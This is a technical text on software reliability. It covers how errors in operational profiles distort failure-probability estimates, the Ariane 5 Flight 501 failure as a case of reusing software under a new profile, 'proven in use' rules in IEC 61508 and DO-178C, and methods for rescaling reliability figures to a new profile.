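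## How much errors in the profile matter: experiments from 1994 to 2010

Most teams estimate their profile before anyone uses the product, so they rely on Musa's view that a flawed profile is better than none. From 1994, researchers deliberately added errors to profiles and measured how wrong the reliability figures became. Some found little effect and others found a large one, and a short calculation explains much of the difference.

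### The error formula

Suppose class k really accounts for a share wₖ of use, but planners give it a share vₖ. The profile error for that class is eₖ = vₖ − wₖ. If the class fails with probability θₖ, the planners calculate Σ vₖθₖ when the true failure probability is Σ wₖθₖ, so they are wrong by

Σ eₖθₖ = e₁θ₁ + e₂θ₂ + … + eₙθₙ.

Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the errors add up to zero. Whatever planners wrongly give to some classes, they take from others. Let D be half the sum of the absolute errors, ½ Σ |eₖ|, which is the fraction of use that planners have put in the wrong class. The result is worst when they have moved all of D between the class that fails most often and the class that fails least often. Therefore

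|Σ eₖθₖ| ≤ D (θmax − θmin).

Errors in the profile don't matter if all classes fail equally often, because the gap is then zero, but even a tiny error can matter a great deal if a rare class fails often.

Some invented failure rates for Fone Follower illustrate both cases. Suppose that recovery from hardware failure fails once in ten attempts and every other operation fails once in 10,000. Recovery makes up one operation in a million, so the overall failure probability is 0.0001001. If planners put fax calls at 25% of use instead of 15%, and take the difference from voice calls, they have assigned a tenth of all use to the wrong kind of call. The overall failure probability doesn't change, because both kinds of call fail equally often.

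Suppose that recovery really makes up one operation in 1,000. Planners who assume one in a million assign only 0.0999% of use to the wrong operations, about a hundredth as much as in the fax example. But the true failure probability is 0.0001999, twice what they calculated. Planners at a small company could easily make this error by copying Musa's figures if their hardware also failed every ten hours but they ran only 100 operations an hour.

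The bound is exact for the recovery error but too loose to be useful for the fax error, where it allows the failure probability to be wrong by about 0.01, or 100 times its actual value. For a better estimate, planners need to know which classes they have confused, as well as how much use they have assigned to the wrong classes.

Musa (1994), in *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors*, compared the relative error in one operation's share with the resulting relative error in failure intensity. The error formula gives a simple relation between the two. Suppose planners overestimate one operation's share by a fraction r and shrink all the other shares in proportion. If the operation really accounts for a share w of use and a share f of failures, the relative error in the failure probability is

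r (f − w) / (1 − w).

An operation therefore matters to the extent that its share of failures differs from its share of use. For the user who runs operation A 99% of the time, operation B accounts for 1% of use and about half of the failures. Overestimating B's share of use by 10% would make the failure probability about 5% too high. In the Fone Follower example, recovery causes about 0.1% of failures, so overestimating its share of use by 10% would raise the failure probability by only about 0.01%.

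For any operation that accounts for less than half of all use, the relative error in the failure probability never exceeds the relative error in the operation's share. This supports Musa's optimism about common operations, whose shares planners can usually estimate to within 10% or 20%. The bound is less reassuring for rare operations, because planners with no data on them may misjudge their shares by a factor of 1,000, as in the recovery example.

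The calculation so far assumes that each class's failure probability is correct. If testers also choose the wrong mix of inputs within a class, they measure some θ′ₖ instead of θₖ, and the total error becomes

Σ eₖθ′ₖ + Σ wₖ(θ′ₖ − θₖ).

The second term can be larger than the first. In the earlier example of fax calls to three kinds of destination, testers who chose the three equally often would measure a failure rate of 0.67% for fax calls instead of 0.1%. Since fax calls are 15% of operations, this would add 0.085 percentage points to the measured overall failure rate even if every operation's share were correct.

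### Testing and repairing with the wrong profile

In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors* (1994), Chen, Mathur and Rego studied profile error in simulated programs. Their software generated random flow graphs, networks of program steps joined by the possible routes between them. The researchers introduced an error into the profile and calculated how much the reliability estimates changed.

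They tried four reliability growth models. These were Musa and Okumoto's 1984 model, the Goel-Okumoto model (which has the same exponential form as Musa's basic model), and two versions of these that also took account of code coverage, the proportion of the code that the tests had run. With all four, the error in the reliability estimate grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile. *Investigating Coverage-Reliability Relationship and Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, by Chen, Garg and colleagues, reports the same result for the two models without coverage. Both papers call for more robust models.

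Nonlinear growth is consistent with the error formula, in which doubling every eₖ doubles the result, because the formula describes a program that stays the same, while growth models describe one that programmers are repairing. During repair, a wrong profile gives the classes the wrong weights and also leads testers to neglect some classes, so more faults remain in them.

To see how the two effects combine, suppose users divide their time equally between classes A and B, each of which starts with a failure probability of 1%. Testers find and repair faults, and a class that receives a share v of the tests ends with a failure probability of 0.01 × e^(−4v).

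| Share of tests in A / B | Failure probability of A / B after testing | Estimate from the tests | Actual figure in use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.135% / 0.135% | 0.135% | 0.135% | 0 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.091% / 0.202% | 0.135% | 0.146% | 0.011 points |
| 70% / 30% | 0.061% / 0.301% | 0.133% | 0.181% | 0.048 points |
| 90% / 10% | 0.027% / 0.670% | 0.092% | 0.349% | 0.257 points |

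Each time the profile error doubles, from 10 to 20 to 40 percentage points, the error in the estimate more than quadruples. The testers also get no warning that their estimate is wrong, because those who neglect B most get the lowest estimated failure rate, 0.092%, for the program that fails most often in use.

More reassuringly, Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs. testing accuracy*, found that errors in the profile did not heavily affect the accuracy of growth models, although the size of the effect depended on how accurately the testers had tested the software. They used a program whose faults they already knew, so they could calculate its actual reliability at each stage of testing with Nelson's method. They then compared this with the predictions of several growth models for different profiles.

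The error formula suggests why testing would make a difference. Thorough testing reduces the failure probability of every class and narrows the gap between the best and worst classes, so assigning use to the wrong class distorts the estimate less. In the example above, five times as much testing with the 60/40 split would reduce the error in the estimate from 0.011 percentage points to about 0.00003.

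However, the error rises from about 8% to 19% of the actual failure probability. A team that needs a failure probability below one in 1,000 could safely ignore an error of 0.00003 percentage points, but a team trying to show that its program fails less than once in a million demands could not. In this example, the actual figure is about 1.7 in a million, while the tests suggest 1.4.

Chen and colleagues could precisely control the errors in their simulations, but the faults in random flow graphs may not be distributed as they are in real programs. Pasquini and colleagues used a single program, and their result could have been quite different if its most serious faults had been in a class that one of the profiles neglected. The two findings are therefore compatible, and neither gives a general figure for how much profile error a project can tolerate.

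In *Sensitivity of Two Coverage-Based Software Reliability Models to Variations*, da Silva, Crespo and colleagues (2010) examined two growth models that rely on coverage, using different profiles. The profile affects which code the tests reach and how soon, even though a piece of code counts as covered once a test has run it, however rarely users need it. Chen and colleagues had already found nonlinear errors in the two models to which they added coverage.

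### Errors in a chain of use

In a Markov chain, planners can make an error at every step, and a user may pass through the same step many times. In *Assessing the sensitivity to usage profile changes in test planning*, Wesslén, Runeson and Regnell (2000) made many random changes to a usage model at once and simulated the effect on Nelson's estimate. Profile errors had less effect when the model was sparse, with only a few actions available at each step. The number of test cases also had an important influence on how sensitive the estimate was to these errors.

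Weyns (2008), in *Dependability of IT Systems in Emergency Situations*, includes a formula worked out with Per Runeson that avoids most of the simulation. Suppose that a fraction δ of the choices in state k goes to state l instead of state m. If an average run visits state k v times, and a run from state l or m ends successfully with probability sₗ or sₘ, the reliability changes by approximately

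δ × v × (sₗ − sₘ).

Like the earlier bound, this multiplies the misplaced use by a gap in reliability, but here each visit to the state repeats the error.

Weyns and Runeson tried the formula on a chain with 12 states from Poore and colleagues' paper on certification. Its reliability is 0.9899, and an average run takes about 67 steps. State 5 gets about 9.9 visits per run. If one percentage point of its choices goes to state 3, from which success is least likely, instead of state 1, from which it is most likely, the formula gives

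0.01 × 9.9 × (0.9879 − 0.9899) = −0.0002.

An exact calculation confirms this, with the chance of failure rising from 1.01% to 1.03%, which few users would notice. The effect is small because the chance of success is nearly the same from every state. If state 5 had instead become less reliable, so that the percentage point went straight to failure, the program's reliability would fall by 8.9 percentage points.

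They then changed all 144 transition probabilities between these states at random, by about half a percentage point each. The formula predicted that the reliability would vary with a standard deviation of 0.00022, and 1,000 simulations gave 0.00023. When they doubled the size of the changes, the formula still worked in about 90% of the simulations. In the rest, the reliability changed much more than predicted, because some of the probabilities are so small that an error of one or two percentage points alters how the whole system behaves.

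Most transitions in a usage model have a probability of zero because the modellers believe that nobody can make them. In one variation, Weyns and Runeson let the random changes raise these probabilities above zero. Reliability fell in almost every simulation, by 0.00058 on average, or about 6% of the original chance of failure. The new transitions took probability away from the existing ones, many of which led back to state 1. Errors of this kind do not cancel out, so a modeller who often forgets what users can do may consistently overestimate reliability in a chain like this one.

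Weyns and Martin Höst later applied the method to the website of their research group at Lund University. They began with about 200,000 requests that the web server had logged over about ten weeks. After they removed automated visitors, images, repeated loads of the same page and single-page visits, only about 5% remained. From these they built a chain with 216 states, in which a visit succeeded with probability 0.984.

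They estimated the uncertainty in the profile in two ways. Treating the log as a random sample of unchanging use gave a standard deviation of 0.00094 in the reliability, or about 6% of the probability of failure. Assuming instead that every transition probability was uncertain by 10% gave 0.00083, or about 5%. Profile error on this scale would hardly affect any decision about the site.

The choice of oracle mattered far more. The failure rate was 1.6% of visits, of which 1.5 percentage points came from visitors requesting pages they had no permission to see and only 0.1 points from broken links. The server is correct to refuse access, although a visitor who expected to get in may see it as a failure. Counting only broken links would reduce the failure rate by a factor of 16.

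Nobody made important changes to the website during those ten weeks, so the 5% and 6% figures apply to a stable period. Weyns expects use to change abruptly after a site is updated, by an amount that is hard to predict. The 10% figure is an assumption about how uncertain the profile is, and we cannot tell from the log whether it would be large enough after a redesign.

### Rarely used parts

The finding that profile errors have the largest relative effect on rarely run parts is based on upper bounds. Kamavaram and Goševa-Popstojanova calculated these in 2003 for an online shop, a real-time control program and antenna software from the European Space Agency. Each bound is the most that a profile error could change a part's share of use. It depends on the largest error in the transition probabilities and on how long the program typically takes to reach that part.

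The online shop gives the most extreme figures. Its model describes occasional buyers, and the bound limits how much each function's share of steps could change if heavy buyers used the site instead. The limit is 86% of the current share for browsing, which makes up 36.7% of steps, and 107 times the current share for paying, which makes up only 0.23%. Kamavaram and Goševa-Popstojanova consider such large possible changes in rarely used functions important because programs often handle errors and recovery in code that rarely runs.

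But these are upper limits, and actual changes can be far smaller. The limit for payments would let them make up about a quarter of all steps, which is hard to imagine even for a heavy buyer. Goševa-Popstojanova and Kamavaram's 2004 paper gives the transition probabilities for two profiles of the antenna software, so the limits can be checked directly. From one profile to the other, the second component's share of steps rises from 19.5% to 22.7%, a relative increase of 17%. The third component runs least often and had the highest limit, 81%, but its share rises from 15.0% to 15.6%, a relative increase of only 4%.

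How much a change in use affects reliability also depends on how often the affected part fails. To account for this, Goševa-Popstojanova and Kamavaram treated both the transition probabilities and the component reliabilities as uncertain, and calculated how much each contributed to the variance of the program's reliability. They tested two versions of the antenna software containing real faults from its development, and calculated results for a hypothetical variant with a loop and for a ten-component example from Cheung's 1980 paper.

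| Program | Mean reliability | Share of variance due to the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Antenna software, faults in components 1 and 2 | 0.76 | 8.7% |
| Antenna software, faults in component 2 | 0.88 | 17.9% |
| Variant that sometimes loops | 0.69 | 15.3% |
| Variant that often loops | 0.53 | 44.9% |
| Cheung's ten-component example | 0.83 | 4.5% |

In the first version, the profile consists of the probability that control passes from component 1 to component 2 and the probability that it then passes from component 2 to component 3. Component 2 fails in about 17% of its runs, so an error of ten percentage points in the first probability changes the program's reliability by 1.4 points. Component 3 almost never fails, so the same error in the second probability changes it by only 0.002 points. Although the two probabilities are about equally uncertain, only the first is worth measuring more accurately.

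The loop makes the profile matter more because it sends control back to unreliable components, so an error in the probability of looping changes the number of chances to fail. If nothing failed, the variant that often loops would visit component 1 an average of 2.5 times per run, compared with 1.25 times for the other variant.

How much the profile and the components each contribute to the variance depends on how well the testers know each of them, so the table doesn't show that the profile usually contributes less. If the testers had measured the components' reliabilities four times as precisely in the first version, the profile's share of the variance would rise from 8.7% to about 60%, even though they would know just as much about the profile as before. If teams test more without learning more about their users, the profile will become their main source of uncertainty.

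### Can anyone know the profile?

All these studies compare a wrong profile with one the researchers treat as right. Critics of the method doubt that developers can find the right profile, or that a list of user actions would be enough even if they did.

Estimating an operational profile is difficult partly for practical reasons. Kamavaram and Goševa-Popstojanova give the example of a spacecraft's flight control system, in which physical events activate critical parts of the software and nobody knows beforehand how often those events will occur. A product may also have many groups of users. Building a profile for each group is usually too expensive, so developers settle for a rough average that may describe none of them. People also use programs differently once new functions are added.

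There is some evidence that errors in the profile cause trouble in industry. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), from Bell Laboratories, describes a large system that was tested using an operational profile. Its reliability in the beta test, a trial before general release, differed from the model's prediction. The paper attributes the difference to the profile and describes how the testing process was changed as a result. A wrong growth model could also have caused the difference, but the case at least shows that a team can test from an operational profile and still predict reliability inaccurately.

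Dick Hamlet, who co-wrote Frankl and colleagues' comparison of testing methods, has stressed that the problem is harder for people who write software components for others to build into their products. They may never learn which products contain their component, let alone how people use those products.

Jeffrey Voas and James Whittaker objected that the usual profile also leaves out much of a program's environment, such as the operating system and the other programs competing for memory. Two people may perform the same actions equally often even though one has a full disk. The resulting error belongs in the second term of the error formula, because the shares of the operations are correct but each operation's failure probability comes from testing in the wrong conditions.

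Littlewood and Strigini's broad definition of an input and Juhlin's configuration profile can both accommodate the objection. But a broader definition gives planners more to estimate. If each of ten operations can run in 20 environments, there are 200 shares to estimate instead of ten, and there may be no data for most of them.

Rare conditions are the hardest to represent in a profile. Weyns cites the North American blackout of August 2003. An unusual combination of events and alarm conditions triggered a software fault in an alarm system, and the resulting failure contributed to the blackout. A profile of normal operation would have given that combination a probability close to zero, so tests drawn from the profile would almost certainly have missed it. Emergencies can also change how people use ordinary systems, for example when a storm damages telephone lines just as more people call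 for help.

One reply is to test outside the normal profile as well, which Voas and Keith Miller recommended in 1995 to find rare kinds of failure. The error formula gives another reason to do this. Planners may not be able to reduce D, the share of use they have misplaced, but developers can reduce the failure probability of the worst class. If they improved Fone Follower's hardware recovery so that it failed once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in ten, underestimating its share of use by a factor of 1,000 would leave the true overall failure probability only 0.9% above the estimate, rather than double the estimate as before the improvement.

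Planners can also work with a range of profiles instead of a single one. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) notes that knowing the exact profile before release is difficult, if not impossible. It shows that the best testing plan for one profile may perform quite badly for another, and recommends a plan that does reasonably well for all plausible profiles. Such a plan may be slightly worse than the best plan for the actual profile, but it avoids the worst outcomes.

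Reliability figures can also be given as ranges. If planners know only that hardware recovery accounts for between one in a million and one in 1,000 operations, they can report an overall failure probability between 0.00010 and 0.00020. They need to measure hardware recovery's share more precisely only if the customer requires a failure probability lower than 0.00020, such as 0.00015.

A third approach treats the profile as provisional. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) bases a procedure on the 2016 edition of IEEE 1633. In this procedure, the team updates its reliability models when use changes, identifies the classes where further changes would matter most, and runs extra tests on them. Other methods recalculate an existing figure for a new profile. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) also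 derives a maximum failure rate that in some cases holds for any new profile.

These replies are convincing when planners are unsure about the shares of classes they have listed and tested. They are much weaker when users do something not on the list, or when the software runs in conditions that nobody considered. The team then has no failure probability to put into the formula, and widening the range for the known shares does not provide one.

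## Ariane 5 and the reuse of proven software, from 1996

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Software that had worked on Ariane 4 received a value that had never occurred there, and both guidance units shut down. In the terms of the last section, this was an extreme profile error, because the new use consisted entirely of a kind of input that was missing from the old one. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) puts the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs (some 370 million US dollars) and a year's delay to the programme. Most of what follows comes from *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report published within seven weeks by an inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions.

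### How the rocket was lost

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units, which measured its orientation and movement. The main computer used their data to steer the engine nozzles. The two units had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup.

Before launch, each unit has to work out which way is down and which way is north. This process, called alignment, assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless after liftoff. On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers still let it run for 50 seconds after the units switched to flight mode. If the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, controllers could then restart the countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989.

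Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need the feature. Its engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The board presumed they thought it unwise to change something that worked. Flight mode began three seconds before the main engine's ignition sequence, so alignment continued until 47 seconds after the sequence started, or about 40 seconds into the flight.

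During alignment, the software calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It converted this number from a 64-bit floating-point format to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. At 36.7 seconds, ten seconds before alignment was due to end, the number became too large, the conversion failed, and the backup unit stopped. The active unit stopped for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later.

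The active unit now sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which interpreted it as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the force of the air separated the boosters from the main stage, and the self-destruct system fired.

The developers knew that such conversions could fail, and they identified seven variables at risk. They protected only four, to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they believed that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data.

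The belief was correct for Ariane 4. As a rough illustration, suppose the horizontal bias grew steadily from lift-off on both rockets, but five times as fast on Ariane 5, where it reached the limit after about 30 seconds. On Ariane 4 it would then have reached only about 27% of the limit by the time alignment ended. Engineers checking past Ariane 4 flights for near misses would have found none.

The backup unit was designed to protect against hardware breakdowns. If each unit breaks down independently on one flight in 1,000, both will break down on only one in a million. But two copies of a program that receive the same input fail together, so the backup gave no protection against a software fault. The specification made the failure worse by requiring a unit to shut down after any exception (an error that the processor detects while running a program). The board thought the units could have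 kept running and supplied their best estimates instead.

### What the tests left out

The supplier tested the unit rigorously for conditions such as vibration, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 required, but never with the new rocket's countdown and trajectory. The companies involved had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. According to Lions, engineers could have exposed the failure on the ground by feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation.

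A separate facility simulated complete Ariane 5 flights with much of the real equipment, but used software models in place of the two inertial units. The project had originally planned to include the units and feed them artificial signals. It dropped this plan in 1992 for four reasons: the units should already have passed their own tests, the artificial signals would not be precise enough, only a model could simulate some breakdowns, and the units ran on a one-millisecond cycle while the simulator ran on a six-millisecond cycle.

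The board accepted these reasons as technically valid but thought it risky to assume that separate tests, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated the unit for Ariane 5. The project had tested the software and the trajectory only separately. After the accident, engineers ran the software on the trajectory of the lost flight and reproduced the failure.

### Two rockets, two profiles

Littlewood and Strigini suggest counting a whole flight as one demand, and that works well here. Flights then fall into two classes, depending on whether the horizontal bias stays within 16 bits while alignment is running.

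| Class of flight | Share on Ariane 4 | Share on Ariane 5 | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal bias fits in 16 bits | practically 1 | practically 0 | θ, very small |
| Horizontal bias does not fit | practically 0 | practically 1 | 1 |

For the same code, the formula from the first section gives a failure probability of θ on Ariane 4 and 1 on Ariane 5. D, the fraction of use in the wrong class, is practically 1, its maximum.

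Ariane 4's record was evidence only about θ. More Ariane 4 flights without a failure would have lowered the upper limit on θ, but none of them would have belonged to the second class.

An operational profile could have revealed the problem only if planners had divided the inputs finely enough. In a list of operations like Musa's, "align the platform" would occur once per flight on both rockets, so the two profiles would look identical. To show the difference, planners would have had to make horizontal velocity, or the trajectory as a whole, a key input variable.

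The trajectory was not an obscure variable, although it is easier to identify after the accident. The unit exists to measure motion, and Ariane 5 moved differently from Ariane 4. Anyone describing the inputs that the unit would receive on Ariane 5 could hardly have avoided the trajectory. But the companies had decided not to describe those inputs, and people who thought the trajectory irrelevant to the specification might have left it out of a profile too.

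The software was certain to fail on Ariane 5's planned trajectory, so a single realistic test would have found the failure. An operational profile that included the trajectory would therefore have been enough, even with inaccurate probabilities.

Engineers would have had to study the design to discover that alignment was useless after lift-off, or that shutting down both units was a dangerous response to an error. A profile would not have revealed either problem.

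### The dispute over the cause

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, call the accident a "reuse specification error". They argue that the analysis that left the conversion unprotected was right for Ariane 4, but that the requirement that the value fit in 16 bits appeared only in an obscure part of a document and nowhere in the code. They propose that every reusable piece of software have a contract stating which inputs it accepts and what it will do with them. Meyer's programming language, Eiffel, has contracts built in. Jézéquel and Meyer think contracts would probably have prevented the crash, mainly because reviewers would have checked that every use of the conversion met its stated condition.

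Ken Garlington, who developed flight control software at Lockheed Martin, doubted nearly every step of this argument. In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, Garlington (1997) points out that the developers considered an overflow improbable and might not have written the condition down. Even the contract that Jézéquel and Meyer wrote with hindsight has mistakes. It applies to a conversion between integers, but the failure occurred in converting a floating-point number. It also sets no lower limit, although a large negative number would have overflowed too.

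Garlington's strongest objection is that reviewers can check such a condition only if they know both the largest value the code accepts and the largest value the rocket will produce. A contract gives only the first, and the companies had deliberately left the data for the second out of the specification. A contract also wouldn't have helped in testing unless the tests used the new trajectory, and those tests would have revealed the problem without a contract because the unit would have shut down. Garlington therefore considers a realistic test of the whole system a more dependable safeguard.

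Robert Dewar, a prominent supporter of Ada, the language used for the unit's software, made a similar complaint. He wrote that almost any extra care at this point would have avoided the crash, so the accident is poor evidence for one language over another. Jézéquel, who collected these comments on a web page, replied there that contracts are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but that it is necessary to check a component's specification before using it in a new setting.

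Gérard Le Lann, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, thought both sides paid too much attention to software. In *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, he argues that the only root cause was a mistake in system engineering, the work of dividing a rocket into parts and specifying what each must do. Only someone who knew Ariane 5 as a whole could have told the programmers that alignment was unnecessary after lift-off. Le Lann notes that alignment was switched off after lift-off on the next two Ariane 5 flights, so correcting the conversion did not affect their outcome.

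Those flights show that switching off alignment was enough to prevent the failure, though protecting the conversion or keeping the processors running would also have prevented it. Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5*, lists five diagnoses, from programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers, accepts all of them, and adds a sixth, poor risk management. Leaving the conversion unprotected was the right decision when the developers made it, but it became wrong when the rocket changed, and nobody reconsidered it.

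Much of the dispute is about which of several necessary conditions to call the cause. For anyone deciding whether to reuse software, it matters more which check is least likely to fail. A test on the planned trajectory doesn't require anyone to guess beforehand which variable will cause trouble. A written limit is easier to check and covers trajectories that the testers don't try, but it depends on the original developers having noticed and recorded it. The board recommended both. It wanted specifications and test requirements to include trajectory data, and engineers to identify the hidden assumptions in all flight software and compare them with the equipment's restrictions on use.

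### "Proven in use" in IEC 61508

Engineers often want to reuse software because it has a good record, and some safety standards let them count that record as evidence. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic safety systems such as those that shut down chemical plants. The current edition, from 2010, has four safety integrity levels. Each level corresponds to a range of failure probabilities, and level 4 is the strictest.

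One way to justify existing software under this standard is to show that it is "proven in use". The software must have a clearly limited function, and the evidence must concern a specific configuration of it. Its previous conditions of use, which the standard explains as the operational profile, must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. If the conditions differ, engineers must analyse and test the effect of the differences. They can count as evidence only periods of use in which someone would have detected and reported failures.

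Annex D in Part 7 of the standard explains how much past use is enough. Ladkin (2016), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, quotes its opening, which offers only "initial guidelines" on the subject. The simplest method requires that past demands follow the same distribution as future ones, that they are independent, that engineers would have noticed any failure, and that there were none. To be 99% confident that the failure probability is below p, engineers need enough failure-free demands, n, to bring (1 − p)ⁿ down to 1%, which is about

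n = 4.6 / p.

For 95% confidence, 3/p is enough. The same calculation works for hours of continuous operation if p is a failure rate. The table uses the most lenient end of each level, and the strictest end needs about ten times as much.

| Safety integrity level | Failure probability on demand below | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour below | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
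| 1 | 0.1 | 44 | 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 460 | 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 million |
| 3 | 0.001 | 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ | 46 million |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 460 million |

A thousand units running day and night would accumulate the hours needed for level 1 in less than three weeks, but would need 52 years for level 4. This is one reason Littlewood thinks that anyone can claim only relatively modest reliability on scientific grounds.

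Poor records raise the number of hours required further. If users report only half of all failures, engineers need twice as many hours without a report to support the same claim. Each update also, strictly speaking, resets the count of hours to zero, because the new version is a different program.

### Objections to the rule

The mathematician Peter Ladkin, who has worked on the standard's committees, reported that Germany's national committee considered the 2010 criteria inappropriate. In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, Ladkin (2013) wrote that many of the people who maintain the standard were also dissatisfied with them. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) call the information in Annex D sparse and sometimes misleading, and set out to write a replacement.

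The hardest condition to meet is similarity of use. In the mailing-list discussion that followed Ladkin's message, Peter Bishop, who had run the experiments on reactor shutdown programs, said it was "pretty tricky" to show that two environments are the same. Bishop (2013), in *RE : Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, was also unsure whether a good record supports any claim when the environments differ.

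Even a small difference between the old and new uses can matter. If one demand in 100 in the new use is of a kind that never occurred in the old use and that nobody has tested, the record alone cannot rule out a failure on every such demand. However long the record is, it therefore cannot support a claim of fewer than one failure in 100 demands, which levels 2, 3 and 4 all require.

Another participant in the discussion argued that Ariane 5 disproves the assumption behind such statistics. *RE : Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* quotes a reply that the accident only violated one of the method's main conditions, since the inputs on the two rockets had no overlap. Many individual sensor readings must have occurred on both rockets, but whole flights did not overlap in the respect that mattered, so the reply is a fair defence of the mathematics. It is less reassuring about the rule in practice,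 because Ariane's engineers believed the conditions of use were sufficiently close and could have signed a statement to that effect.

Some critics reject statistical evaluation of software altogether, arguing that software failures come from design mistakes rather than chance. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replies that the examples in one such attack do not meet the conditions the statistics require. A Bernoulli process is a series of independent trials with a constant chance of failure, so the practical difficulty is again to show that the profile is stable and that the new one matches it.

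The whole third edition of the standard is expected to be published in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Voting on Part 7 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) lists new wording, explanations and examples for "proven in use" among the main changes to Annex D. The new Part 3, on software, includes requirements from a separate 2016 specification and, according to IEC, extends them to the two most demanding grades of software.

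### Service history in civil aviation

The main guidance for aircraft software is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It allows developers to use "product service history" as an alternative way of meeting some of its objectives, if the certification authority agrees to their plan.

Developers have to show that the history is relevant and that there is enough of it. Relevance depends on whether the earlier aircraft or equipment used the same functions in a similar environment, and on whether the developers kept track of versions and changes. If the environments differ, they must do more verification. They also have to show that their system for reporting problems was good enough to catch failures in service, and they have to analyse the problems it recorded.

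DO-178C does not set a fixed number of hours of service history. The amount needed depends on how serious a failure would be, how much the old and new environments differ, which objectives the history is meant to meet, and what other evidence exists. An authority can therefore give a short but highly relevant history more weight than a long one from a different kind of aircraft. The outcome is also harder to predict, so developers may collect years of records before learning whether the authority will accept them.

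The guidance also warns against assigning software a failure rate based on the level of rigour used in its development. A purely statistical argument would rarely be possible for the most critical functions anyway. To show at 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion flight hours, developers would need about 4.6 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 150 years to fly that many hours.

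Service history therefore usually supplements other evidence, such as reviews and tests against requirements. In both aviation and industry, engineers have to judge whether two uses are similar enough, and neither set of rules has a formula for reducing a claim when the old and new profiles only partly overlap.

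## Recalculating a reliability figure for a new profile, 2002 to 2020

Earlier test results can still be useful after a change in how the software is used. If engineers know how the share of each class of demands has changed, they can calculate how much higher the failure probability might now be and how many of the old tests still count. Much of the work on these calculations comes from the Centre for Software Reliability at City University in London.

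### The ratio rule

Suppose class k had a share wₖ of the old use and has a share w′ₖ of the new use. If people use each class in the same way as before, its failure probability θₖ stays the same. The new overall failure probability is then

p′ = Σ w′ₖθₖ = Σ (w′ₖ/wₖ) wₖθₖ.

Each term is the class's old contribution multiplied by the ratio of its new share to its old one. If S is the largest of these ratios, no contribution can grow by more than a factor of S, so

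p′ ≤ S p.

For example, a program runs 3,000 tests drawn from the old profile without a failure, which gives a 95% upper bound on p of 3/3,000, or 0.001. One class then grows from 1% of use to 20%, while everything else shrinks from 99% to 80%. S is 20, so the upper bound rises to 0.02.

The bound rises so much because only about 30 of the 3,000 tests fell in the class that grew. Thirty successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of up to 9.5% in that class, which would make 1.9% of all demands fail in the new use. The rule therefore gives a bound only slightly higher than the tests require. The program's actual failure probability may be much lower than the bound. If all its failures came from the other classes, the change in use would reduce that probability by 19%.

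The rule gives no useful bound for a class that was never tested, because wₖ is zero and the ratio is infinite. The only safe assumption is that every demand in that class fails. For Ariane 5, where practically every flight belonged to such a class, the bound would have been 1.

Engineers also have to believe that the mix of inputs within each class has stayed the same. Narrower classes make this easier to believe but tend to have more extreme ratios. If the class that grew contains a special case that rose from 0.1% of use to 10%, S becomes 100 and the bound rises to 0.1, because only about three tests covered that case.

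### Weighting the old outcomes

When some of the old tests failed, engineers can also estimate p′ directly. In importance weighting, they multiply each test's outcome by the ratio r = w′ₖ/wₖ for its class and take the average:

p̂′ = (1/n) Σ rᵢφᵢ,

where φᵢ is 1 if test i failed and 0 if it passed. This is the correction that testers use in importance sampling, applied to tests that somebody has already run. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, describe its use for autonomous vehicles, where an algorithm often picks the difficult versions of a driving situation for testing.

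The estimate is right on average, but a single test result can change it greatly. Suppose three of the 3,000 tests failed, one of them in the class that grew. The estimate is 0.001 for the old use and (20 + 2 × 0.81)/3,000, or 0.0072, for the new use. The estimate for the new use would have been 0.0005 if that one test had passed, and 0.014 if one more test in the same class had failed.

When failures are rare, the variance of the estimate is approximately

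(1/n) Σ w′ₖ rₖ θₖ.

For n new tests drawn from the new profile, the variance would be the same sum without rₖ. If all the failures are in the class that grew, the old tests therefore give 20 times the variance, so 3,000 of them give an estimate only as precise as 150 new ones would.

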